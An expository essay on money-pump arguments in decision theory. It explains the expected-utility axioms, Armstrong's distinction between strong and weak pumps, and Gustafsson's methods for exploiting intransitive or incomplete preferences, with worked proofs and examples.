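# Money pumps as a test of consistent preferences: strong and weak pumps

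## What a money pump is and which axioms it tests

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent given its preferences, that leaves the agent where it would have been anyway but with less money. An agent is anyone or anything that can weigh options and act, usually a person. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that preferences should have a certain structure, and especially that they should not be cyclical. The argument is part of decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together.

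*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) sets the standard example in a dean's office in 1955. A candidate is considering three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank outweighs $500 of salary, but prefers C to A, because a $1,000 difference outweighs rank. The candidate starts with an offer of A. When the dean hints that C might be available, the candidate pays him $20 to swap A for C, then $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract again but has lost $60, and the dean is hinting at C again.

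In this example, the candidate is the agent, whose preferences are being tested, and the dean is the exploiter, who offers the trades. The agent's holdings are what it has at a given moment, such as a contract and some cash, and a trade replaces part of them with something else. A ≥ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A > B, if A ≥ B holds and B ≥ A does not. It is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, if both hold. In this notation, the candidate's preferences are A > B > C > A.

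### Lotteries and the four axioms

Unlike a contract, many options have uncertain outcomes. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and it is resolved when chance determines which outcome occurs. The notation pA + (1−p)B stands for the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. For example, ½A + ½C is a coin toss between the full professorship and the assistant professorship, so the agent gets only one of them. A and B may themselves be lotteries, and the ordinary laws of probability then apply. A one-in-two chance of ½A + ½C is therefore a one-in-four chance of A and a one-in-four chance of C.

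In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed a set of conditions, or axioms, on preferences between lotteries. Modern accounts usually list four.

Completeness holds if, for any two options, the agent likes at least one of them at least as much as the other. Someone choosing between an apple and an orange may find them too different to compare, and so neither prefer one to the other nor regard them as equally good. This is a preferential gap, and Gustafsson distinguishes it from indifference by adding a small loss to one option. If the person were indifferent, having to give up a cent with the apple would make them prefer the orange. If they have a preferential gap, they may still find the two options too different to compare.

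Transitivity holds if A ≥ B and B ≥ C together guarantee A ≥ C. The candidate in the dean's office violates it, and so does a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and likes three better. The drinker is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but strictly prefers three to one. These preferences still satisfy acyclicity, a weaker condition under which no chain of strict preferences leads from an option back to itself. The candidate's preferences violate acyclicity as well.

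Continuity requires that if A ≥ B ≥ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and the lottery pA + (1−p)C. A person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, violates continuity if they would refuse any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. Many people believe they feel this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though doing so carries a very small chance of death.

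Independence holds if mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. Formally, if A ≥ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≥ pB + (1−p)C for every C and every p from 0 to 1. Someone might prefer $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, to avoid the risk of getting nothing, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since both of those options carry that risk. Mixing each option in the first pair with "nothing" at p = ⅔ produces the second pair. The sure million becomes a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and the one-in-two chance of $3 million becomes a one-in-three chance. The preference reverses even though both options were mixed with the same third option in the same proportion, which violates independence.

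Together the four axioms yield expected utility. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern is that an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery L with outcomes O₁, O₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, that quantity is

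EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility ¾ · 1 + ¼ · 0 = ¾. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. If Amsterdam instead has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has utility 4, and these numbers describe the same preferences.

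No such numbers exist for the candidate, because they would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). None exist for the person with the millions either. If winning nothing has utility 0, preferring the sure million requires u($1M) > ½u($3M). The other preference requires ⅓u($3M) > ⅔u($1M). Multiplying both sides by 3/2 gives ½u($3M) > u($1M), which contradicts the first requirement.

### The general definition, and why the exploiter can charge

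*Money pumping* (Armstrong, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, defines a money pump as a series of trades that brings the agent back to where it started. Every trade must be indifferent or advantageous to the agent, and at least one must be advantageous. A trade is advantageous if the agent strictly prefers what it gets to what it gives up, and indifferent if it likes the two equally.

All three of the dean's swaps are advantageous, but the definition doesn't require that. The coffee drinker, starting with three lumps of sugar, doesn't object to swapping that cup for one with two lumps, and then for one with a single lump, because neither swap makes a difference the drinker can taste. Going from one lump back to three is an improvement, so the exploiter charges a cent for it. The drinker ends up with three lumps again and a cent less. Armstrong assumes that an agent accepts a trade when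 indifferent to it. Someone who refused such trades would stop this pump at the first swap, but would need another way to stop the dean's.

The exploiter can charge for an advantageous trade because the agent gains from it by its own standards and would still gain after giving up a small part of the improvement. Gustafsson makes this exact with the notion of a souring. A souring of A, written A⁻, is certainly worse than A in one respect the agent cares about, such as a cent less money, and otherwise the same. He assumes that if a rational agent strictly prefers A to B, there is some souring of A, perhaps a minute one, for which A > A⁻ > B. The agent therefore prefers A to B by some margin, and the price has to fit within that margin. In the dean's office, this must hold for each of the three swaps. The candidate accepts the last swap only if they prefer a full professorship at a total cost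 of $60 to an associate professorship at a total cost of $40.

Without an assumption of this kind, the agent could say that it prefers C to A, but never by enough to give up anything for it. Gustafsson's assumption rules this out, but he admits that an agent might care only about things that come in indivisible steps, such as money in the smallest coin. There may then be no souring of A small enough to rank between A and B. His remedy is to have the agent accept a lottery between A and A⁻ in place of A, with the probability of A⁻ as low as it needs to be. The exploiter then collects only sometimes, but still risks nothing.

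The loss in a money pump does not have to be money. If an agent does not care about having more money, losing some is not irrational, and a tester would have to make the options worse in some other respect the agent cares about, such as time or comfort.

### Origins, and the difference from a Dutch book

The dean is a later version of the "cynical department head" in Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955). They credited Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with the inspiration. Their Mr. S. has the same three job options and the same circular preferences. He pays $25 to move from assistant to associate professor and another $25 to move up to full professor. He is walking away satisfied when the department head calls him back and offers him the assistant professorship again.

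Davidson and colleagues used the trades as an illustration. Their main argument was that Mr. S. cannot make a rational choice. They held that a rational choice is one to which the agent prefers no alternative, and whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another. Later writers have understood the case as showing that Mr. S. pays for something he could have kept for free, but Gustafsson doubts that Davidson and colleagues meant to show this. The name "money pump" came later, in a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

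Some accounts trace the idea further back, to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", but his remark there is a precursor of a related argument, the Dutch book. Ramsey wrote that a cunning bettor could take money for certain from a person whose attitudes broke the laws of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, he made the remark only in passing.

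A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent regards as fair but that together guarantee a loss. It exploits the odds at which the agent will bet, which reflect its degrees of belief. The encyclopedia's shorter supplement, also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, gives a simple example. An agent believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its denial to degree 0.51, which add up to more than 1. The agent will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. A bookmaker sells the agent both bets for a total of $1.02. Exactly one of them returns $1, so the agent loses 2 cents whether or not the statement is true.

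A money pump does not require this sort of mistake. The candidate in the dean's office is not uncertain about anything, and where a pump does use lotteries, both sides can be given the same probabilities. An agent with coherent degrees of belief can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The buyer of the two bets, meanwhile, may well rank the three contracts without a cycle. The bookmaker can also sell both bets at once, whereas the dean has to make his offers one after another, which gives the candidate a chance to anticipate the later ones.

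Money pump and Dutch book arguments have a similar aim. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis on Dutch books. Lewis pointed out that there are not many "sneaky Dutchmen" about, and that one can always refuse to do business with them. He thought the loss matters because it reveals that the agent holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. Defenders of money pumps mostly treat the lost money as a symptom of inconsistency too, although whether exploitability proves irrationality is still disputed.

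### The job of the test

A money pump tests whether an exploiter could profit from an agent's preferences and, if so, which axiom they violate. The tester looks for a series of trades that the agent would accept given those preferences, then compares the agent's final holdings with what it would have had without trading.

A money pump is weak evidence of inconsistent preferences unless the preferences stay the same throughout the trades. Davidson and colleagues noted that they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if he had changed his mind about the jobs between his second and third choices. Armstrong excludes agents who reverse a preference merely because the options are reworded, since such agents are easy to exploit whatever their other preferences. The exploiter must also know nothing about the coming trades that the agent does not. A dealer who buys a painting cheaply because only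 the dealer knows who painted it profits from the seller's ignorance, and the seller's preferences may be consistent.

Money pumps test some of the four axioms better than others. Gustafsson builds pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but he assumes completeness when arguing for transitivity, and assumes both when arguing for the version of independence that expected utility theory requires. A tester who wants to identify which axiom has failed should therefore look first for preferential gaps, which violate completeness.

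For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump. The candy eater would give up a fixed amount, such as half a bar, to remove any chance of death, no matter how small. An exploiter who offers this protection gets the half bar for almost nothing, but still has to deliver in the rare case where the danger is real. Gustafsson also describes a rule that ranks lotteries by their worst outcomes first. The rule satisfies the other three axioms but violates continuity, and no exploiter can inflict a certain loss on an agent who follows it. An agent can therefore be safe from every money pump without maximising expected utility.

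Armstrong assumes completeness and continuity and tests the other two axioms. He uses what he calls strong money pumps to test transitivity and weak ones to test independence. The two kinds of pump differ in what counts as the agent being back where it started.

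## Two meanings of ending where you started: strong and weak pumps

*Money pumping* defines a strong pump as one that returns the agent and the exploiter to the situations in which they started, except that the agent has paid the exploiter's charges. Both hold the same assets and lotteries as before, and no lottery has been resolved. A weak pump returns them, again apart from the charges, to the situations they would have been in had they never traded, and lotteries may have been resolved along the way.

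Each definition compares the agent's final holdings with a baseline. For a strong pump, the baseline is what the agent held before the first trade. For a weak pump, it is what the agent would have held at the end if it had refused every offer. A tester can look up the agent's starting holdings, but has to work out what it would have held without trading.

### Where the two baselines agree and where they part

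If only trading changes an agent's holdings, an agent who refuses every trade ends with what they started with, so the two baselines are the same. For example, someone who owns a bicycle in the morning and turns down every offer for it still owns it in the evening. The same is true of a lottery ticket before the draw. On Friday, a ticket for Saturday's raffle is still the same ticket, even if its owner has swapped it away and back.

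After the raffle, the two baselines differ. Nobody can restore the agent's starting holdings, which included a ticket with a chance of winning, because the ticket has already won or lost. But the exploiter can still leave the agent with what it would have had by keeping the ticket, which is the prize if the ticket won and nothing if it lost.

Every strong pump is also a weak pump. Armstrong does not state this explicitly, but it follows from the definitions. In a strong pump no lottery has come due, so an agent that refused every offer would still have its starting holdings. The trades return the agent to those same holdings, apart from the charges. It therefore has what it would have had without trading, apart from the charges, as the definition of a weak pump requires. A pump in which a lottery comes due can also meet the weak definition, but it cannot meet the strong one. Below, "only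 weak" refers to weak pumps of this kind.

A weak pump is therefore "weak" in the logical sense that its conditions are easier to satisfy. Every strong pump is also a weak pump, so an agent immune to all weak pumps is immune to all strong ones. This is why Armstrong assumes transitivity before he connects weak pumps with independence. Without transitivity, an agent could satisfy independence and still be vulnerable to a strong pump, and therefore to a weak one.

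The derivation depends on holdings not changing by themselves. If a loaf of bread goes stale during the trades, the agent cannot get back the fresh loaf it started with, but refusing to trade would not have kept the loaf fresh either. The no-trade baseline handles such cases without adjustment, so it is the better general standard for exploitation. Gustafsson uses it throughout and does not divide pumps into strong and weak. His central principle is that a rational agent who knows what offers are coming does not end up with a souring of what it would have had by refusing them all.

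The agent's final outcome has to be compared with what it would have had by walking away, not with just any result it could have reached. Gustafsson shows why with a case he calls the Three-Way Money Pump. An agent with circular preferences over A, B and C first chooses among three branches. Whichever it takes, it ends up with a slightly soured A, B or C that it could have had unsoured by choosing differently. But if the agent started with A and ends with a soured B or C, it has not paid for something it already had. Since it prefers C to A, it may even prefer the soured C to the A it would have kept by refusing. The exploiter also has to give up B or C to collect the charge. Gustafsson concludes that the scheme does not work as exploitation.

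### Why a weak pump is still a certain loss

In a weak pump, the comparison with not trading has to hold separately for each way the lotteries could turn out. If a coin toss decides the agent's lottery, then on heads the agent must end up with what it would have had on heads without trading, and likewise on tails. A series of trades that leaves the agent ahead on heads and behind on tails is a gamble, not a pump, even if the agent usually loses. Gustafsson's pump against violations of independence meets this standard, because however the chance event turns out, the agent ends up with a souring of what it would have had by refusing every offer.

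Whether the loss is certain depends on when the exploiter charges. If the exploiter charges for a trade before the toss, the agent loses money on heads and on tails. If the exploiter charges only for a trade offered after heads, the agent loses money on heads and breaks even on tails. The agent is never better off in this second case, but a tester who wants a certain loss should charge before the toss. Even then, the loss is certain only once the agent has accepted the trades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about Dutch books, where a "sure loss" means a loss if the bets are placed and settled.

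The literature on betting uses the word "weak" differently. Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2017), in *Weak Dutch Books with Imprecise Previsions*, describe a weak Dutch book as a set of bets from which the agent can break even or lose but never gain. Suppose someone is so sure of two events that they pay $1 for each of two bets, each returning $1 if its event happens. They break even if both events happen and lose money otherwise. Their degrees of belief can still be coherent, and they may assign zero probability to losing. Someone who accepts a weak Dutch book may therefore lose nothing, whereas the victim of a weak pump who pays before the draw loses money whatever happens.

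### Checking a series of trades

Before comparing any holdings, a tester should confirm that each trade is indifferent or advantageous to the agent, and at least one advantageous, given everything the exploiter knows about the offers. The rest of the check has five steps:

1. List what the agent holds before the first trade, including pending lotteries and the event that decides each one.
2. List what it holds after the last trade, with the exploiter's charges in a separate total.
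3. Work out what it would hold at that point if it had refused every offer.
4. Note which lotteries came due between the first trade and the last.
5. If none did, compare the final holdings with the starting holdings. If any did, compare the final holdings with the no-trade holdings, once for each way the draws could have gone.

If no lottery came due and the final holdings match the starting holdings, the series is a strong pump. If a lottery came due and the holdings match in every outcome, the series is a weak pump. If they fail to match in any outcome, the series is not a money pump.

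The first step requires the deciding event because probabilities alone are not enough. A ticket that pays $10 on heads and a ticket that pays $10 on tails offer the same chances, but an agent that swaps one for the other will have a different amount of money after the toss than if it had kept the original.

Suppose a train passenger prefers a window seat to an aisle seat, an aisle seat to a table seat, and a table seat to a window seat. The passenger has a window seat and a ticket for next week's raffle. An exploiter swaps the window seat for a table seat, the table seat for an aisle seat, and the aisle seat for the original window seat, charging 5 cents each time. The passenger now has the same seat and raffle ticket, but 15 cents less. This is a strong pump because the passenger has lost the money before any lottery is drawn.

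If the raffle had taken place between the second and third swaps, the same series would be only a weak pump under Armstrong's wording, even though the raffle had nothing to do with the seats and the exploiter could start again at once. A tester can avoid this odd result by listing only the holdings that the trades involve.

In the second example, a coin toss decides a raffle. The agent has a ticket that wins a bicycle on heads and nothing on tails. It prefers a bicycle to a guitar, but before the toss it prefers a ticket that wins a guitar on heads to the ticket it has, which violates independence. The exploiter charges 10 cents to swap the tickets. If the coin then lands heads, the exploiter offers the bicycle in exchange for the guitar, and the agent accepts.

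The agent ends up with the same prize it would have had without trading, a bicycle on heads and nothing on tails, but with 10 cents less either way. The pump is only weak because the original ticket no longer offers a chance at anything.

The third example is a series of trades that loses money but is not a pump. An agent that cares only about its average winnings has $11. It pays $10 for a ticket that returns $25 on heads, then $1 to exchange it for a ticket that returns $30 on heads. Both trades are advantageous, because the first ticket is worth $12.50 on average and the second $15. The coin lands tails and the agent has nothing left, when it could have kept $11. But on heads it would have had $30, so the trades leave it worse off in only one of the two outcomes. The agent was unlucky, and its preferences satisfy all four axioms.

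Insurance differs from a money pump for the same reason. In the comments under *Money pumping*, one reader asked whether most regrettable decisions would count as weak pumps, and another described insurance as a business whose customers repeatedly make bets they later regret. Fire insurance leaves a householder worse off if there is no fire, but better off if the house burns down.

Armstrong pointed out that if uncertainty makes an agent nervous, an exploiter who charges to remove it may be running a weak pump or selling relief from worry. He thought most people see it as a service at the time and as a money pump afterwards. The answer depends on whether the relief counts as one of the agent's holdings. Gustafsson requires the description of an outcome to include everything the agent cares about, so by that rule the relief counts if the agent values it for itself.

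A series of trades can also pass the comparison of holdings without being a pump. Another reader suggested that people who pay fund managers, not knowing they could do as well themselves, are victims of weak pumps. The objection was that the manager profits from the clients' ignorance, while money pumps are about preferences and not beliefs. Even if the clients end up with what they would have had, less the fee, they agreed to the trades because of a false belief. A further reply granted that a client's preferences might violate independence, but said that one would have to vary the situation to find out.

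### Strict pumps and the trinket

Armstrong also separates pumps by how much the agent likes the trades. A pump is strict if every trade in it is advantageous. It is non-strict if at least one trade is advantageous and at least one is merely indifferent. This distinction is independent of the one between strong and weak, so there are four kinds of pump:

| | Strict | Non-strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | The dean's contracts and the train seats | The coffee drinker's cups |
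| **Only weak** | The raffle, if the agent prefers the bicycle to the guitar | The raffle, if the agent likes the bicycle and the guitar equally |

In most cases an exploiter can turn a non-strict pump into a strict one. Armstrong's method is to add a tiny trinket to each indifferent trade, which makes it advantageous, and to get the trinkets back later. Suppose the exploiter adds a mint to each of the coffee drinker's two indifferent swaps, from three lumps of sugar to two and from two to one. The drinker gains a little from each swap and then has two mints and a cup with one lump. The exploiter then offers a cup with three lumps in return for that cup, both mints and a cent. The drinker accepts if the better taste is worth more than the mints and the cent together, and ends up with the original cup, no mints and a cent less.

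The advantageous trade can also come first. A comment under the post describes an agent who would happily swap a penny for a pen and is indifferent about swapping the pen for a paperclip, or the paperclip for a penny. The exploiter sells the agent the pen for two cents, takes it back in exchange for a paperclip, then buys back the paperclip for a penny, leaving the agent a cent down. If the agent needs an incentive to make the last two swaps, the exploiter can add a fraction of a cent to each and still profit, as long as the additions total less than a cent.

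The trinket works only if adding it to one of two options the agent is indifferent between makes the agent prefer that option. Armstrong mentions "odd preference systems" for which the distinction between strict and non-strict still matters, and Gustafsson has an example that fits. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the free Austin trip and a Boston trip that costs $1. They still prefer the free Boston trip to the one that costs $1. Taking a dollar off the price of the Boston trip therefore improves it, but not enough to make them prefer it to the Austin trip.

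Gustafsson himself breaks an indifference by souring one option (making it slightly worse) instead of making the other slightly better. He assumes that if an agent is indifferent between two options, souring one makes the agent prefer the other. He concedes that this assumption is a special case of transitivity, so an argument for transitivity that relies on it partly assumes its conclusion. He replies that an indifference that persists after souring behaves like a preferential gap, and that a pump designed for gaps will work on it.

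A trinket can also fail because the agent is reluctant to trade. One reader of Armstrong's post proposed an agent that accepts an exchange only if the new item is worth about 10% more than the old one, because any exchange might go wrong. A mint would not persuade this agent to swap cups. The exploiter would need larger trinkets, and the drinker might not prefer three lumps to one strongly enough for the exploiter to recover them. Another reader replied that such an agent is safe from pumps but will pass up some guaranteed gains.

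### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

Gustafsson's terms "forcing" and "non-forcing" are easy to confuse with "strong" and "weak". A pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploiter at every step. It is non-forcing if rationality permits going along at every step but also permits refusing at some step. Whether the agent must accept the offers is a separate question from what it has at the end.

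Gustafsson's example of a non-forcing pump uses an apple and an orange that a person cannot compare. The person starts with the apple, swaps it for the orange, then gives up the orange and a cent to get the apple back. Neither swap is irrational by itself, and someone who makes both has paid for an apple they already had. But the person could just as reasonably keep the orange, and then the exploiter has only exchanged one fruit for another. Gustafsson therefore considers non-forcing pumps implausible as ways of making money. Under Armstrong's definition, this series of trades is not a money pump at all, because a trade across a preferential gap is neither indifferent nor advantageous.

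The coffee drinker's pump is strong but non-forcing, because a person may reasonably refuse a swap that makes no difference to them. Even a strict pump need not be forcing. A candidate who judges each of the dean's offers on its own has to accept all three, but one who knows the offers in advance can see where the second swap leads and refuse it.

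## Building a strong pump from circular preferences

To build a strong pump, a tester looks for a loop in the agent's preferences, then offers the options in an order in which the agent likes each one at least as much as the one before. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the agent to compare the options two at a time, and record whether it prefers one or likes both equally.
2. Look for a loop, such as A ≥ B ≥ C ≥ A, that contains at least one strict preference.
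3. Go round the loop in reverse. An agent that holds A gets an offer of C, then of B, then of A again.
4. Charge for a trade in which the agent strictly prefers what it receives.

The exploiter must also start with the options the agent doesn't hold. The dean, for instance, must have contracts B and C ready before he makes his first offer.

### Finding a loop

Asking about every pair of n options takes n(n−1)/2 questions, so three options take three questions and five take ten. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, reports that several writers expect loops mainly where the options differ in more than one respect. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners. X was very intelligent, plain and well off, Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students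 had circular preferences, all preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In each of those pairs, the preferred partner is better in two of the three respects.

The direction of the loops matters more here than their number. If the students had answered at random, about 16 of them would still have had circular preferences, but roughly half of those loops would have run the other way. A tester with only one agent can't make this comparison, so they should repeat the questions to see whether the same loop appears again.

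Loops also arise when people ignore small differences in one respect until they add up. Amos Tversky found in 1969 that some people preferred a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 8-in-24 chance of $4.75, and so on down to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00, but preferred the last gamble to the first. In a similar example from Fishburn, an employee might prefer a 90% chance of a 6% pay rise to a 72% chance of an 8% rise, and prefer that to a 61% chance of a 10% rise. But 10% is so much more than 6% that the employee prefers the last option to the first. Fishburn thinks such preferences may be quite reasonable.

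Before making any offers, the tester should check that each option is the same outcome in every comparison. Gustafsson describes a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but mountaineering to staying at home. If the only alternative is mountaineering, staying at home makes the traveller a coward. "Staying at home" then refers to two different outcomes, and the apparent loop may be an ordinary ranking of four options.

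### The dean's trades as a ledger

The dean's candidate has the loop A > B > C > A and starts with A, the full professorship. The dean therefore offers C, then B, then A:

| Trade | Candidate gives | Candidate gets | Change in salary | Change in rank | Contract held | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | A | $0 |
| 1 | A and $20 | C | +$1,000 | two steps down | C | $20 |
| 2 | C and $20 | B | −$500 | one step up | B | $40 |
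| 3 | B and $20 | A | −$500 | one step up | A | $60 |

The changes in salary and the changes in rank each add up to zero. Only the last column has a net change. The dean has the contracts he started with, B and C, and no lottery has come due, so this is a strong pump.

Since all three links are strict, the dean can charge three times, but one charge would be enough. In the bare version of the pump that Gustafsson analyses, the first two swaps are free and the agent pays only to get A back. This version is easier to defend because the free swaps give the candidate exactly the choices the tester asked them about. If the dean charges every time, the tester has to assume that the candidate would still rank the contracts the same way after losing $20 or $40.

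### Why immunity to strong pumps requires transitivity

*Money pumping* proves that if an agent's preferences are complete, and consistent in the sense that rewording alone does not reverse them, the agent is immune to strong pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive. Armstrong originally required continuity as well, but the proof does not use it, and he noted in an addendum that his results do not need it.

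In a two-sentence proof, Armstrong identifies a strong pump with a sequence of preferences that returns to its first option and contains at least one strict link. Such a sequence is possible only if transitivity fails, so transitive agents are immune to strong pumps. The theorem also requires the converse, that every agent with intransitive preferences is open to a strong pump, and only this part needs completeness.

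Suppose first that the agent's preferences are transitive, and that someone has nevertheless found a strong pump. Call the agent's successive holdings, leaving out the charges, H₀, H₁, …, Hₙ. The pump is strong, so Hₙ is the same as H₀. The agent accepts every trade, so it likes each holding at least as much as the one before, and at least one trade is advantageous. Call that trade the one from Hₖ₋₁ to Hₖ, so that

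Hₖ > Hₖ₋₁

The remaining trades lead from Hₖ to Hₙ, which is H₀, and from there to Hₖ₋₁. None of them makes the agent worse off by its own standards, so transitivity gives

Hₖ₋₁ ≥ Hₖ

But Hₖ > Hₖ₋₁ means that Hₖ₋₁ ≥ Hₖ does not hold. The two results contradict each other, so there is no such pump.

Now suppose that transitivity fails. Then there are three options for which A ≥ B and B ≥ C hold but A ≥ C does not. By completeness, the agent likes at least one of A and C at least as much as the other. Since A ≥ C is false, C ≥ A must be true, and the two facts together mean that C > A. The agent therefore has the loop

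A ≥ B ≥ C > A

The exploiter can start with an agent that holds C, swap C for B and B for A without charge, and then sell C back for A and a cent. The agent accepts the first two trades because it gets something it likes at least as much, and the third because it strictly prefers C to A. It ends up holding C again but has lost a cent, so it is not immune.

If completeness failed, A ≥ C could be false because of a preferential gap between A and C, and the exploiter would have no strict preference to charge the agent for satisfying. The construction also assumes, following Armstrong and Gustafsson, that the agent accepts trades to which it is indifferent and that it would give up some small amount for anything it strictly prefers.

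The proof also shows that, if an agent's preferences are complete, the tester can look for a loop by checking the options three at a time. Every failure of transitivity involves just three options, so an agent with a long loop must also have a loop of three with a strict link. Someone whose preferences form a loop through Tversky's five lotteries, for example, must have such a loop among three of them.

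### What strict pumps test

Armstrong also claims in *Money pumping* that an agent is immune to strict strong pumps, in which every trade is advantageous, if and only if its preferences are strictly transitive, meaning that A > B and B > C together guarantee A > C. The "if" half is correct. A strictly transitive agent cannot have a loop of strict preferences, because transitivity would then imply A > A, which is impossible.

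The other half fails, although neither Armstrong nor the readers who commented on his post point this out. The counterexample follows directly from his definitions. Suppose the dean's candidate still prefers A to B and B to C, but decides that the extra $1,000 exactly makes up for the lower rank, and so likes C and A equally:

A > B > C ~ A

These preferences violate strict transitivity, which requires A > C. But they contain no loop of strict preferences, because the candidate does not strictly prefer C to A or B. If the dean offers only trades that the candidate strictly prefers, he can move the candidate from C to B and then from B to A, but no further. The candidate then has A, which they like at least as much as C, the contract they started with.

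An agent is therefore immune to strict strong pumps if and only if its strict preferences are acyclic, whether or not its preferences are complete. Every strict strong pump follows a cycle of strict preferences in reverse, and every such cycle gives the exploiter a strict strong pump.

For an agent with complete preferences, a loop of three that violates transitivity must have one, two or three strict links:

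| Preferences | Transitivity | Strict transitivity | Acyclicity | Strong pump with these three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C > A | Fails | Fails | Fails | Strict |
| A > B > C ~ A | Fails | Fails | Holds | Non-strict only |
| A > B ~ C ~ A | Fails | Holds | Holds | Non-strict only |

Armstrong's companion claim becomes true if the exploiter may also offer soured versions of the options and souring always breaks a tie. In the counterexample, the exploiter can then offer A⁻, a version of A soured so slightly that the candidate still prefers it to B. The candidate likes C as much as the original A, so souring A breaks the tie and the candidate prefers C to A⁻. This gives a cycle of strict preferences, B > C > A⁻ > B.

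### Turning ties into strict preferences

The coffee drinker who cares only about taste has the preferences in the last row of the table, where A is three lumps of sugar, B is one and C is two. Gustafsson also describes a drinker who wants to cut down on sugar and takes the cup with less whenever two cups taste the same. This drinker prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three, but has a sweet tooth and so prefers three lumps to one. Because there are no ties, an exploiter could run a strong pump with the cups as they are.

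For the drinker who cares only about taste, Gustafsson creates the missing strict preferences by souring. Suppose this drinker would pay up to 5 cents to have three lumps instead of one, and consider three offers: one lump for free, two lumps for 1 cent, and three lumps for 2 cents. The drinker prefers one free lump to two lumps for 1 cent, because the cups taste the same and one is cheaper. They prefer two lumps for 1 cent to three for 2 cents for the same reason. But they prefer three lumps for 2 cents to one free lump, because the better taste is worth more than 2 cents. In symbols,

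B > C⁻ > A⁻ > B

An exploiter can use this loop the same way as the pump with mints, charging 4 cents for the swap from one lump to three and handing back 1 cent for each of the other two swaps.

The derivation uses two assumptions twice each, that a strict preference has a margin and that souring breaks a tie. The second is a special case of transitivity, and it fails for someone who likes the Austin trip and the Boston trip equally at either price.

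The same method works for longer loops. Gustafsson looks for a place where a tie comes just before a strict preference, X ~ Y > Z, and replaces Y with a slightly soured Y⁻, which gives X > Y⁻ > Z. Repeating this removes the ties one by one. But the exploiter may not need a long loop. Fishburn describes an example of Duncan Luce's in which a person who likes coffee without sugar can't detect one extra grain, but does notice once there are enough of them. If 200 grains is the smallest amount the person dislikes compared with none, the exploiter can swap the person's plain cup for one with 199 grains, swap that for one with 200, and charge for the return to a plain cup. The first two trades are ties, so the exploiter has to pay for only two inducements.

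### Replacing the options with lotteries

Gustafsson has another way to remove ties, which does not assume that souring breaks them. It relies on a principle of dominance: if one lottery is at least as good as another however chance turns out, and better in some case that has a positive probability, the agent should prefer it. Suppose the coffee drinker can have one of three tickets, each of which gives a cup that depends on the roll of a die:

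| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ticket | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Blue ticket | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Green ticket | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

The red ticket is better than the blue one if the die shows 1 or 2, since the drinker prefers three lumps to one. On any other roll, the two cups taste the same to the drinker. By dominance, the drinker should prefer red to blue. In the same way, the drinker should prefer blue to green because of rolls of 5 or 6, and green to red because of rolls of 3 or 4. The preferences between the tickets form a strict loop, even though the drinker is indifferent between the cups in two of the three pairs. To keep the pump strong, the exploiter has to complete the trades before anyone rolls the die.

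Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, raises two objections to an earlier version of this argument. One is that the tester cannot dictate the agent's probabilities. If the drinker is convinced that the die will never show 1 or 2, the red ticket loses its advantage over the blue one, which breaks the strict loop. Mongin describes what remains in such a case as a well-behaved ordering. That seems too generous, because the drinker would be indifferent between red and blue but still prefer blue to green and green to red, so an exploiter could still run a non-strict pump.

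Mongin's other objection is that the event that decides the lottery may change how much the agent likes the options. His example is a rock climber choosing between Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso for next year. If the climber is in excellent shape, all three climbs will be equally dull, and if in mediocre shape, they will be equally horrendous. The climber will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if in fair shape, and even then will have no preference between Monte Rosa and either of the others. Tickets that depend on the climber's fitness therefore produce only one strict preference, but a strict loop needs three.

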